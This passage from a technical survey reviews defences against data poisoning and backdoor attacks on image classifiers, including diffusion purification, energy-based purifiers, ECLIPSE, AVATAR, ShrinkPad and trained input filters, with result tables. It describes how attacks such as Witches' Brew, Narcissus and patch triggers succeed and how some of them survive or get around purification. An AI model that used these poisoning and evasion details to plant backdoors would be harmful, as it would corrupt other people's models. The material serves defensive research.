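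At $\sigma=0.1$, then, the noise is no larger than the perturbation. Stronger noise wouldn't erase the perturbation by itself either, because the noise is independent at each of the 3,072 values and mostly cancels out when a network adds up evidence across the whole image. This helps explain why training on noisy photographs did so little against availability poisons.

Most of the removal happens in the second step, when a diffusion model reconstructs the picture. The model has learned what photographs look like, and it tends to remove whatever doesn't belong in one, including the perturbation. The noise level determines how much of the picture the model can change. If the defender adds little noise, the model treats the picture as nearly clean and leaves most of it unchanged.

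The model can reconstruct the picture in a single pass or in many small steps. One of the small steps is

$$\bar x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\big(\bar x_t+\beta_t\,s_\phi(\bar x_t,t)\big)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t$$

where $\beta_t$ is the amount of noise that belongs to step $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ is a little fresh noise. The network $s_\phi$ estimates which changes would make the picture more probable at that noise level. A single pass gives roughly the average of all the photographs that could lie behind the noisy one, and such an average is blurry. Many small steps lead to one plausible photograph with sharper detail, some of it invented.

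In both versions, too little noise leaves the poison in place, while too much destroys the content of the photograph. A purified photograph of a cat may then look like something else but still be labelled "cat".

### Results on targeted poisons and clean-label backdoors

Hong and colleagues used an off-the-shelf diffusion model in a single pass. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker altered up to 500 of the 50,000 training photographs, and the researchers ran each attack 100 times on different targets.

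Four of the seven attacks were targeted: Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, which are for fine-tuning, and Witches' Brew. Poison Frogs is the original feature-collision attack. Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope surround the target with poisons in feature space, and Bullseye Polytope places the target near the centre. The remaining three were clean-label backdoors: the label-consistent attack, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent. Sleeper Agent is meant for training from scratch.

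The label-consistent and Hidden Trigger backdoors succeeded at most 7% of the time without any filter, so they are a weak test of purification. The table shows the other five. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets, for attackers who knew the victim's network.

| Attack and budget | No filter | $\sigma=0.1$ | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs, 16/255 | 68.8% (93.6%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) | 0% (90.8%) |
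| Convex Polytope, 16/255 | 12.2% (93.7%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) | 1% (90.8%) |
| Bullseye Polytope, 16/255 | 100% (93.5%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) | 1% (90.8%) |
| Witches' Brew, 16/255 | 65% (92.3%) | 9% (86.5%) | 3% (71.9%) | 9% (46.0%) |
| Sleeper Agent, 16/255 | 35% (92.4%) | 17% (86.1%) | 8% (73.0%) | 9.5% (47.0%) |
| Witches' Brew, $\ell_2$ | 71% (92.2%) | 54% (86.4%) | 10% (72.3%) | 11% (46.7%) |
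| Sleeper Agent, $\ell_2$ | 40.5% (92.4%) | 66.5% (84.4%) | 19.5% (71.8%) | 13% (46.8%) |

The defence works almost perfectly against fine-tuning attacks. Light noise stops Bullseye Polytope every time and lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. Accuracy probably falls so little because the pretrained network had already learned its features from sharp photographs.

Training from scratch is harder to protect. At $\sigma=0.1$, Witches' Brew still succeeds in 9% of runs, and accuracy falls by almost six points to 86.5%. If a model with that accuracy spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would choose the attacker's class only about 1.5% of the time, so ordinary mistakes don't explain the remaining successes. At $\sigma=0.5$ the same calculation gives 6%, so many of the apparent successes there may come from the model's poor accuracy. Using $\sigma=0.25$ would reduce the attack's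 success rate to 3%, but it would also lower accuracy by 20 points, which is a large loss for protection against an attack that changes the answer for one photograph.

The results under the $\ell_2$ budget are worse. An $\ell_2$ length of 3.48 allows a change of 16 steps at every value, or about 51 steps at a tenth of the values. The second kind of change is well above the light noise at $\sigma=0.1$, which may be why Witches' Brew keeps a success rate of 54%. With purification, Sleeper Agent's success rate rises from 40.5% to 66.5%, and from 39.5% to 44.5% when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. The cause isn't clear, but the increase means that a defender who purifies too lightly can end up worse off than one who does nothing.

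The right amount of noise also depends on the dataset. Hong and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning attacks with 250 poisons on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. At $\sigma=0.1$, success fell from 79% to 3% for Poison Frogs and from 95% to 14.6% for Convex Polytope, but Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time. They report that $\sigma=0.25$ reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate to between 10% and 15%. A defender who tuned the noise level on CIFAR-10 would have had no protection against Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet.

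Purification lowers accuracy more when there is little training data. In a test that used 2,500 photographs for fine-tuning, noise at $\sigma=0.5$ lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 55.8% in the Bullseye Polytope runs. With 50,000 photographs, the same noise lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Starting from a pretrained network can recover some of the accuracy lost in training from scratch. With a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and $\sigma=0.25$, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 79.0% and Witches' Brew never succeeded. Some of this protection came from pretraining, which reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 14% without any purification. Pretraining alone also cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 4%. Adding purification at $\sigma=0.25$ gave 5% attack success and only 66.4% accuracy, compared with 0% and 92.7% for purification with the network from the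 main experiments.

The method also yields a certificate for targeted poisons if the defender trains many models on separately purified copies of the data. The success rates above come from single training runs, so the certificate does not cover them.

### Purification compared with other defences

Hong and colleagues tested five other defences against the 16/255 attacks. One, FrieNDs, adds random noise and "friendly" noise, which the defender computes in advance to do little harm to accuracy. Another, run-off election, trains 250 models and combines their votes. It suits only training from scratch, so it has no result for Bullseye Polytope.

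| Defence | Bullseye Polytope | Witches' Brew | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0% (93.5%) | 9% (86.5%) | 17% (86.0%) |
| Adversarial training | 96% (90.3%) | 2% (66.5%) | 6% (69.0%) |
| DP-SGD | 7% (93.9%) | 4% (76.0%) | 5% (74.8%) |
| FrieNDs | 10% (90.2%) | 8% (87.6%) | 14% (87.4%) |
| Run-off election | – | 10% (70.2%) | 12% (68.6%) |

Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 does almost nothing against Bullseye Polytope. The researchers suggest that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so the training may perturb them little further. Against the two attacks on training from scratch, adversarial training and DP-SGD (differentially private training) stop more attempts than diffusion does, but they reduce accuracy by another 10 to 20 points.

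Hong and colleagues call their defence by far the most effective of those available. Their results support this for Bullseye Polytope, but when training from scratch, FrieNDs gives slightly lower attack success and slightly higher accuracy on both attacks, though the differences in success could be due to chance. Diffusion has a practical advantage, because the defender purifies the data once and can then train any network on it in the usual way.

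The fifth comparison was with Deep k-NN, a detector that removes training photographs whose nearest neighbours in feature space mostly have other labels. It found 431 of the 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but the rest were enough for the attack to succeed 25% of the time. Against Witches' Brew, it found only 31 poisons and discarded 464 clean photographs, yet the attack succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 9% for diffusion.

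The Witches' Brew result is hard to explain. Removing 31 of 500 poisons shouldn't disable an attack that otherwise succeeds in 65% of runs. Losing about 1% of the training photographs also shouldn't lower accuracy to 86.3%, since Fowl and colleagues removed a fifth of theirs and lost less than a point of accuracy. Something besides the removal may have differed in the Witches' Brew experiment.

### Moving a picture towards lower energy

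Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, tested a diffusion purifier alongside one that doesn't begin with a large dose of noise. An energy-based model assigns each picture a number, its energy, which is low for natural-looking pictures. The probability of a picture $x$ is

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\big(-\mathcal G_\theta(x)\big)\,q(x)$$

where $\mathcal G_\theta$ is the energy, $q$ is a simple reference distribution and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The purifier changes the picture in small steps:

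$$x_{\tau+\Delta\tau}=x_\tau-\Delta\tau\,\nabla\mathcal G_\theta(x_\tau)+\sqrt{2\Delta\tau}\;\varepsilon_\tau$$

Each step of this procedure, called Langevin dynamics, moves the picture slightly in the direction that lowers its energy and adds a little random noise $\varepsilon_\tau$. It resembles projected gradient descent in reverse, with changes that make the picture look more ordinary.

The researchers found that poisoned pictures tend to start with higher energy than clean ones. After about 150 purification steps, a poisoned picture was closer to its clean original than to its poisoned version. The diffusion purifier reached the same point after about 75 steps. They trained the diffusion model on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, because it needed to restore pictures rather than create them from scratch.

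In the main experiments, attackers had a budget of 8/255. The researchers used gradient matching (Witches' Brew) and Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor that an attacker can create with little knowledge of the training set. CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. All rows except the last are for models trained from scratch.

| Attack and dataset | No filter | JPEG | Energy-based | Diffusion |
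|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 44% (94.84%) | 0% (90.00%) | 1% (92.98%) | 0% (90.93%) |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 43.95% (94.89%) | 1.78% (92.94%) | 1.39% (92.92%) | 1.64% (90.99%) |
| Narcissus, CINIC-10 | 62.06% (86.32%) | 18.89% (81.06%) | 7.73% (82.37%) | 4.76% (79.35%) |
| Gradient matching, Tiny ImageNet | 26% (65.20%) | 10% (60.01%) | 2% (63.27%) | 0% (50.50%) |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 fine-tuning | 46% (89.84%) | 0% (90.40%) | 0% (87.52%) | 0% (91.53%) |

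On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression protects the models about as well as the purifiers do and takes almost no time. The purifiers do better on the other two datasets. JPEG's average result on CINIC-10 is misleading, because Narcissus still succeeded 92.12% of the time for the worst-affected class, compared with 7.74% for the worst-affected class under the diffusion purifier. But on Tiny ImageNet, the diffusion purifier lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, and the energy-based purifier is clearly the better choice.

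The accuracy on CIFAR-10 is much higher than Hong and colleagues obtained with similar noise. On the standard schedule, 75 diffusion steps correspond to a $\sigma$ of about 0.25, and at that level their networks trained from scratch reached only about 72%. Much of the difference probably comes from reconstructing pictures gradually instead of in one pass, although the diffusion models and training procedures also differed.

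Stronger poisons can still survive purification. When Narcissus poisoned 10% of the training set (every photograph in one class), the attack succeeded 52.48% of the time after energy-based purification and 6.38% after diffusion purification. Also doubling the perturbation limit to 16/255 raised these rates to 77.50% and 69.38%. Alternating between the two purifiers several times worked best against this stronger attack, but only lowered its success rate to 53.79%. Bhat and colleagues needed an extensive search to find good settings for that combination, and a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't easily repeat the search.

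Purifying CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 seconds with diffusion. Training one classifier on the same machine took about 3,690 seconds. A company that trains many models on the same data has to purify it only once.

### Results on availability poisons

In availability poisoning, the purifier has to clean every photograph. In *The Devil's Advocate*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) present their method, AVATAR, as an attack on data protection, because the people who perturb the photographs often own them. AVATAR adds noise up to step 100 of the diffusion process, equivalent to $\sigma$ of about 0.34 on the standard schedule, and then removes it gradually.

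The researchers tested seven poisons on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test photographs for six of them, with two purifiers. One purifier was trained on CIFAR-10 itself and the other on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Training data | No filter | JPEG | CIFAR-10 purifier | ImageNet purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent attack | 11.49% | 79.26% | 87.95% | 86.41% |
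| Error-minimising noise | 24.85% | 84.65% | 90.95% | 90.17% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 7.86% | 83.44% | 90.71% | 89.02% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 20.50% | 83.66% | 88.49% | 88.26% |
| Synthetic noise | 10.82% | 69.03% | 85.69% | 82.97% |
| Autoregressive noise | 12.09% | 85.03% | 91.57% | 90.61% |

A network trained on clean photographs reached 94.50%. Purification therefore recovers most of the lost accuracy and beats JPEG by 5 to 17 points on these poisons. It also lowers accuracy less when there is no poison, since training on purified clean photographs gave 90.16% accuracy, compared with 84.99% for compressed ones. Only greyscale conversion beat AVATAR on any of these poisons, reaching 92.09% on error-minimising noise but 9.57% on the class-targeted adversarial examples.

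Results on larger images were less consistent. On 100 ImageNet classes, AVATAR raised accuracy against class-targeted adversarial examples from 9.14% to 76.52%, close to the 80.05% for clean training. Against robust error-minimising noise, it reached only 39.79%. Purification lowered accuracy against the neural tangent attack from 74.74% to 71.08%, although that attack had little effect even without purification.

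Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a theorem about how much noise is needed. In it, $d$ is the number of values in a picture, $\delta$ the perturbation, and $\Delta$ an average squared distance that measures how much the photographs vary. Let $K$ be $\Delta$ times a positive constant, and let $b=t^*\beta_{t^*}$ measure the noise added up to the chosen step $t^*$. The theorem sets an upper and a lower limit on this noise:

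$$b\le\frac{K}{4d}\qquad\text{and}\qquad b\ge 2\log\frac{4d+2\|\delta\|^2}{K}$$

Within these limits, the expected squared distance between the purified picture and the clean original is at most $2(K+\Delta)$. A larger perturbation raises the lower limit on the noise. The researchers conclude that an owner can't protect a photograph while keeping it looking normal.

The theorem gives this conclusion little support, so the case for AVATAR depends on the experiments. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, $4d$ is 12,288, while $2\|\delta\|^2$ is about 24 for a full 8/255 perturbation, so the size of an invisible perturbation hardly affects the limit. The two limits also allow a suitable $t^*$ only if $K$ is at least about $2.8d$, which puts the guaranteed bound on squared error above $5.6d$. The squared distance between two pictures with values between −1 and 1 is never more than $4d$, so this bound rules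 nothing out.

### Purifying with 2,000 clean photographs

A defender may not have a diffusion model that suits the data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, object that earlier diffusion defences assume access to far too many clean images. They trained a purifier on 2,000 clean images, equal to 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They found that the usual ways of enlarging a small dataset, such as rotating images, made the purifier ineffective against some poisons, perhaps because the model learned to produce altered images. Adding four more copies of each image worked slightly better than using the originals once.

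The method, also called ECLIPSE, adds noise up to step 100 and removes it with this small diffusion model. It then converts each picture to greyscale with 40% probability and adds a little more random noise. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with and without these last two operations.

| Training data | No filter | Diffusion only | ECLIPSE | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 17.58% | 27.45% | 82.80% | 78.35% |
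| Robust error-minimising noise | 27.34% | 35.74% | 82.72% | 81.54% |
| Synthetic noise | 24.48% | 39.93% | 84.58% | 79.55% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 9.01% | 44.97% | 82.85% | 80.93% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 26.16% | 86.63% | 86.13% | 80.77% |
| Autoregressive noise | 10.59% | 83.98% | 87.32% | 81.39% |

The small diffusion model works well against the last two poisons but largely fails against the other four. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the frequency of the poisons' patterns. Random noise quickly swamps fine patterns, but broad ones such as error-minimising noise remain visible. Greyscale conversion then removes much of what is left, as it did without a purifier. Self-ensemble protection resists the diffusion step even though its patterns are fine. Against this poison, leaving out the extra noise lowers accuracy from 82.85% to 41.30%.

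The paper includes a theorem that adding more noise to both the poisoned and clean distributions never moves them further apart. The theorem holds for any poison, but it doesn't establish how much noise is enough. Noise also brings the clean distributions of cats and dogs closer together, so the defender loses useful information along with the poison.

*ECLIPSE* reports poor results for AVATAR, including 27.45% on error-minimising noise, where Dolatabadi and colleagues report 90.95%. The paper's AVATAR figures are identical to those for the diffusion-only version of ECLIPSE, so they reflect a purifier trained on 2,000 photographs and don't contradict the earlier results with a well-trained one.

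More clean photographs didn't always help. Raising their share from 4% to 8% lowered average accuracy across eight poisons from 83.82% to 80.75%, mostly because accuracy on self-ensemble protection fell to 65.51%. A better model may preserve more of the picture, including the remains of the poison. Adding noise up to diffusion step 150 instead of step 50 raised accuracy on self-ensemble protection from 55.07% to 83.99%, but lowered it on most of the other poisons.

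On clean CIFAR-10 data, ECLIPSE lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 90.43%, while JPEG lowered it to 85.23%. When the training data contained a poison that was designed to defeat adversarial training and hardly affects ordinary training, ECLIPSE lowered accuracy from 86.64% to 77.20%.

ECLIPSE's advantage over JPEG almost disappears on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 reached 62.1% accuracy with ECLIPSE and 61.9% with JPEG, averaged over three poisons and clean data. A company with large photographs and few clean examples would gain very little from training its own purifier this way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective against poisons that blur or otherwise filter the whole picture with no norm limit on the change.

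### Purifiers that squeeze the picture

Some newer purifiers don't use diffusion. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a network that rebuilds each picture from a fixed list of learned codes. Because the list is finite, a small perturbation should often leave the chosen codes unchanged, much as JPEG's rounding can remove a small change in brightness. A second network, trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, pushes the output towards natural photographs. The paper reports attack success between 0% and 1.64%, clean accuracy between 91% and 95%, and purification 50 times faster than with diffusion. The attack success and accuracy are close to PureGen's on CIFAR-10, so the main improvement would be speed.

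For availability poisons, *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) cites PRIDM, a diffusion method for recovering protected data, and a purifier based on rate-constrained variational autoencoders, which limit how much information about an image can pass through the network.

All these methods repair pixels but leave labels unchanged. For backdoors with false labels, *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2024) combines diffusion with steps that find suspicious images and correct their labels.

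### Where the clean photographs come from

A purifier can only make images more like those it was trained on, so the defender needs a model trained on suitable pictures. Hong and colleagues describe theirs only as off-the-shelf. Developers commonly train public diffusion models for CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-10 training set, which contains the clean original of every photograph the attacker alters. A company that has just scraped its data wouldn't have a purifier trained on the clean originals. Bhat and colleagues call this a "cheating" baseline, and for their CIFAR-10 experiments they trained their purifier on 70,000 ImageNet pictures instead.

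The overlap may matter less than it seems, because the results hardly changed when Dolatabadi and colleagues split the data so that the purifier and the poisoned set shared no photographs. Their ImageNet purifier also came within three points of the CIFAR-10 one on every poison in the table. For ordinary photographs, then, a defender can download a public model, which weakens the objection in *ECLIPSE* that AVATAR needs the whole clean training set.

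The number of images used to train a purifier seems to matter more than whether their classes match those of the dataset being purified. A purifier trained on roughly 13,000 images from ten ImageNet classes chosen to match CIFAR-10 gave accuracies between 75.91% and 84.88%. One trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, which has different classes from CIFAR-10, gave accuracies between 79.52% and 88.59%.

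A face-recognition test came closer to a scraper's situation. The researchers protected the photographs of 50 people in a collection of 10,572, then purified them with a public diffusion model trained on celebrity faces. Recognition of the protected people recovered for three of the four poisons, but not for the fourth, synthetic noise, which left visible patches on the faces that most people wouldn't want in their photographs.

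Specialised data is harder to purify, because a model of everyday photographs can't be expected to restore images such as X-rays faithfully. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), which studies purification at test time, describes how a diffusion purifier can lower a classifier's accuracy when inputs differ even slightly from the pictures the purifier learned from. Bhat and colleagues, who purified training data, found that accuracy fell noticeably when their diffusion purifier had learned from less similar pictures, such as flowers or faces, but only slightly with their energy-based purifier. Both purifiers still protected against Narcissus.

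The purifier's own training data may be poisoned too. Even then, both of Bhat and colleagues' purifiers reduced Narcissus's success rate to below 2% at 8/255. AVATAR was more sensitive, and when its diffusion model had been trained on class-targeted adversarial examples, accuracy on that same poison recovered only to 35.09%.

If no suitable public model exists, the company could collect the 2,000 photographs that ECLIPSE needs, which is a modest number. But it can't pick them out of its scraped data by eye, because clean-label poisons look clean. It would have to take the photographs itself or get them from a source it trusts.

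## Can input filters stop backdoors that use a visible trigger or a false label?

Purifiers work best on changes that are faint compared with the rest of the picture. Suppose an attacker pastes a yellow square of 3 by 3 pixels into the corner of a frog photograph and labels it "truck". The square can change each pixel it covers by 200 brightness steps or more. Hong and colleagues' purifier adds noise of about 32 steps at $\sigma=0.25$, so the square would still stand out, and a diffusion model might well keep it. Noise strong enough to hide the square would also obscure most of the frog.

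The false label stays in place whatever the filter does, but how much harm it causes depends on what happens to the square.

### One patched frog, three placements

Suppose the company's 50,000 photographs include 500 with the square, 50 from each class, all labelled "truck".

If a filter erases the square before training, the company trains on 450 photographs with false labels and 50 real trucks. Nothing in the pictures now links the 450 to one another, so the network has no simple rule to learn from them. Of the 5,000 frogs, 50 are labelled "truck", which is ordinary label noise of 1%. The network treats a new photograph with the square like any other. The noise would matter more if the attacker had poisoned a larger share of the data.

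If the filter runs only before prediction, the network still learns during training to associate the square with "truck". When the attacker submits a ship with the square, the filter erases the square and the network classifies the image as a ship. The backdoor remains in the network, and it will work if a square gets past the filter or if someone uses the model without the filter.

Now suppose the filter runs both on the training photographs and on those submitted later, and blurs the square into a yellow smudge instead of erasing it. All 500 training photographs then have the smudge and the label "truck", so the network learns to associate the two. Later the attacker, who doesn't need to know about the filter, submits a photograph of a ship with the original square. The filter turns the square into the same smudge, and the network labels the ship "truck".

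| What the filter does to the square | Filter before training only | Filter before prediction only | Filter in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases it | Label noise, no backdoor | Backdoor stays dormant | Label noise, no backdoor |
| Turns it into another fixed pattern | Backdoor for the new pattern, which the original square may also activate | Backdoor may fail | Backdoor works |
| Leaves it alone | Backdoor works | Backdoor works | Backdoor works |

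Real purifiers often behave more like the middle row than the top one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original picture after an adversarial perturbation. More often, they smooth the perturbation into a consistent response. The study did not use patches, but a network can learn a trigger if the purifier responds to it consistently. Zhou and colleagues, who designed the DataElixir purifier, call this risk a residual backdoor. They considered an attacker who runs triggered pictures through the same purifier and submits the results to a model trained on purified data.

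### Moving the trigger before prediction

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, measured how closely the trigger at test time must match the one in training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a black and grey 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the photographs. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut attack success from 100% to below 50%.

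Making the square's pixels a darker grey made the attack much less successful, but making them brighter made no difference. A network may therefore fail to respond to a faded copy of the trigger it learned, but still respond to a stronger one. If this holds more widely, a filter that only fades the square is more useful before prediction than before training.

Li and colleagues used this sensitivity to position to design two simple filters. One flips each incoming picture left to right. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the picture by a few pixels, places it at random within a frame of the original size, and fills the rest with black. If the picture shrinks by four pixels, there are 25 possible placements, and only one leaves the trigger in its corner.

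The researchers tested the filters on three backdoors: a solid square, the same square blended in at 20% strength, and the label-consistent attack, which uses correct labels and a symmetrical trigger. The table gives attack success on a ResNet-34. For the last row, they also applied random flips and shrinking to the training photographs, clean and poisoned.

| Filter | Solid square | Blended square | Label-consistent |
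|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Flip before prediction | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |
| Shrink by 2 before prediction | 14.9% | 18.2% | 24.2% |
| Shrink by 4 before prediction | 1.5% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Shrink by 4 before prediction, random flips and shrinking in training | 100% | 99.5% | 98.7% |

Flipping the image fails against the label-consistent attack because the attack's trigger is symmetrical and looks the same when flipped. Shrinking the image by four pixels works against all three attacks but lowers accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox for backdoor research, says such filters work because they create a mismatch between the trigger seen in training and the one seen at test time.

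In the last row there is no such mismatch, and the filter no longer protects the network. Li and colleagues present this as a stronger attack, in which the attacker transforms the poisoned photographs in advance. This can also happen when a defender uses the same kind of filter in both places, because the network learns to recognise the square wherever the filter puts it. Shrinking the photographs by more than the four pixels used in training reduced attack success again.

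The good results in the middle rows may not apply to a company that scrapes its data. The researchers cropped the photographs at random before adding the square, so the square always appeared in the same place. A poisoned photograph scraped from the web would already contain the square when the company's training program cropped and flipped it. The network would then see the square in many positions, much as in the last row, and ShrinkPad would probably protect the network less.

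Li and colleagues transformed the clean training photographs too, so that the filter wouldn't create a new trigger. If only the poisoned photographs had black edges, the network could have learned to associate black edges with the attacker's class. A company that purified only the photographs a detector had flagged could run into the same problem.

Filters that left the trigger in place were almost useless. Random noise with a spread of 20 brightness steps lowered clean accuracy to 36.4%, but the solid square trigger worked every time. Random shifts in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation never brought attack success below 92%. *ODPure* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that locate objects in pictures. Defocus blur sharply reduced attack success, while changing the contrast hardly affected it.

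### Filters trained to remove triggers

In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022), Do, Harikumar and colleagues trained a network to filter inputs. They assume that the user receives a finished model from a supplier and that it may contain a backdoor. The user can't filter the training data, but has some clean, labelled pictures. For CIFAR-10, they used 7,000 pictures from the test set as the user's clean data and kept the other 3,000 for evaluation.

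Their variational filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture $x$ into a short code $z$ and rebuilds a picture $x^\circ$ from it. Training minimises

$$-\log p_C(y\mid x^\circ)+\lambda_1\|x^\circ-x\|+\lambda_2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $p_C(y\mid x^\circ)$ is the probability that the supplied classifier gives to the correct label $y$ after filtering. The first term therefore preserves the information used for classification, and the second keeps the rebuilt picture close to the original. The third penalises codes whose distribution $q$ differs from a fixed random distribution $p$, which limits how much information about the picture can pass through. This should remove details such as a small trigger. The weight $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the compression. If it is too low, the trigger survives, and if it is too high, the subject of the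 picture is lost too.

The adversarial filter is trained to remove triggers. A second network is trained to generate patterns that, when pasted onto clean pictures, make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer even after filtering. The filter learns to restore the original picture and its label. As the filter improved, the second network tended to produce very large patterns, so the researchers capped their size.

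Do and colleagues tested both filters on five backdoors, each of which succeeded more than 99% of the time without a filter. For comparison, they also tested the autoencoder without its compression term, and Februus, an earlier defence that cuts out the region with most influence on the prediction and fills in the gap. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Februus | Plain autoencoder | Variational filter | Adversarial filter |
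|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several patches | 12.63% | 2.30% | 2.52% | 2.37% |
| Blended noise patterns | 43.59% | 1.01% | 1.22% | 1.14% |
| Blended pictures | 92.67% | 37.48% | 10.52% | 1.96% |
| A different trigger for each picture | 49.52% | 16.35% | 3.07% | 5.30% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 98.70% | 4.82% | 3.96% | 1.22% |

The patches were easy to remove, even with the plain autoencoder. Blended pictures were harder, perhaps because they contain the kinds of shapes that an autoencoder has to preserve. The adversarial filter's training helped most with blended pictures. Februus, which was designed for patches, stopped most patch attacks but reduced clean accuracy by 49 points because it often cut out the object itself.

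The adversarial filter lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points and the variational filter by 6 to 8. After adversarial filtering, the classifier also correctly labelled about 86% of the patched pictures. Results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the blended-picture attack still succeeded 18.40% of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes, since the classifier was only about 79% accurate to begin with.

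To avoid the loss of accuracy, Do and colleagues added a step called filtering-then-contrasting. The classifier labels each picture before and after filtering. If the labels differ, the system treats the picture as triggered and discards it. If they agree, it uses the label from the unfiltered picture. This turns the filter into a detector, like the adapted adversarial-example detectors that Jin and colleagues tested in the same position. With the adversarial filter, the detector missed 1.96% of patched CIFAR-10 pictures. When the classifier had no backdoor, the system still gave no label for 8.63% of clean pictures.

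A company could use the same comparison to check its training data. It could train a network on the scraped photos, run each photo through the filter and look for changes in the predicted label. For the patched frog, the prediction should change from "truck" to "frog", which would reveal both the trigger and the false label. Do and colleagues ran their filters only before prediction, so this use remains untested. The check would need thousands of trusted, labelled photos.

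### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

Recent purifiers for pictures with triggers are designed to work without trusted photographs or access to the model. *BDFirewall* (2025) lists incomplete removal of triggers and heavy computation as the main weaknesses of earlier methods. *ODPure* says that such methods, when used for object detection, are either too weak to disable the trigger or so strong that they destroy details of the objects.

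Some filters alter suspicious areas of an image more than the rest. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SampDetox, which looks for conspicuous triggers and adds strong noise only where it finds them. Another, BDMAE, masks suspicious regions and fills them in. This approach suits a trigger confined to one area, such as a yellow square, but *SemPurify* notes that masking works less well when the trigger covers the whole picture.

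Their own method, SemPurify, blurs the picture to break up any trigger and then redraws the lost detail with Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text. A separate tagging model guides the redrawing by listing what the picture contained before the blurring. In one example, a patch made a classifier mistake a church for a dog. The tags for the patched picture still included "church" and "tower", and none mentioned a dog.

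SemPurify runs only before prediction. Yu and colleagues tested it on classifiers, using three datasets with 5% of the training data poisoned. The triggers were patches of 2 by 2 pixels on small pictures and 9 by 9 pixels on pictures 256 pixels wide. They report that it reliably removes backdoors and preserves the content of the pictures. Such patches cover less than half a percent of the picture, so blurring has a good chance of breaking them up, and larger stickers would be a harder test. The tags could also bring some triggers back. For example, if the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the tagging model may list "sunglasses" and the generator may draw them again.

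These methods also depend on the purifier's own training data being clean. Zhou and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with a patch backdoor, then used it to purify training data. It failed against that backdoor, presumably because it had learned the patch as a normal image feature. It still worked against other triggers and did not add the patch to the images it purified. Zhou and colleagues suggest training a purifier on data from several untrusted sources if no trusted data exists. This only helps if no trigger appears in both the purifier's training data and the data it has to clean.

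### Does resistance to adversarial examples make backdoors easier to plant?

A company may want its model to resist both adversarial examples and backdoors. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that improving resistance to one can weaken resistance to the other. They put a small sticker on correctly labelled photographs of one class, making up 5% of the training data, and compared ordinary training with adversarial training.

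| Dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1%, 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90%, 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4%, 55.5% |

The pattern held for smaller stickers and for stickers in random corners. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. The pattern also held for a training method that makes models provably resistant to small perturbations. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 100%.

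According to Weng and colleagues, the effect occurs because a network that has learned to ignore faint features has to rely on strong ones, and a sticker that always comes with the same label is one of the strongest available. Their maps of which pixels influence the prediction support the first part of this explanation, since the adversarially trained network relied on features that make more sense to people.

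The explanation doesn't fit every result. Barely noticeable stickers that only removed the blue from a few pixels also became more effective. Adding denoising layers inside the network, the part of the experiment closest to an input filter, had mixed effects. On CIFAR-10, the layers raised backdoor success from 64.1% to 99.6% under ordinary training, although they gave no resistance to adversarial examples. On MNIST, they lowered success from 17.2% to 9.6%.

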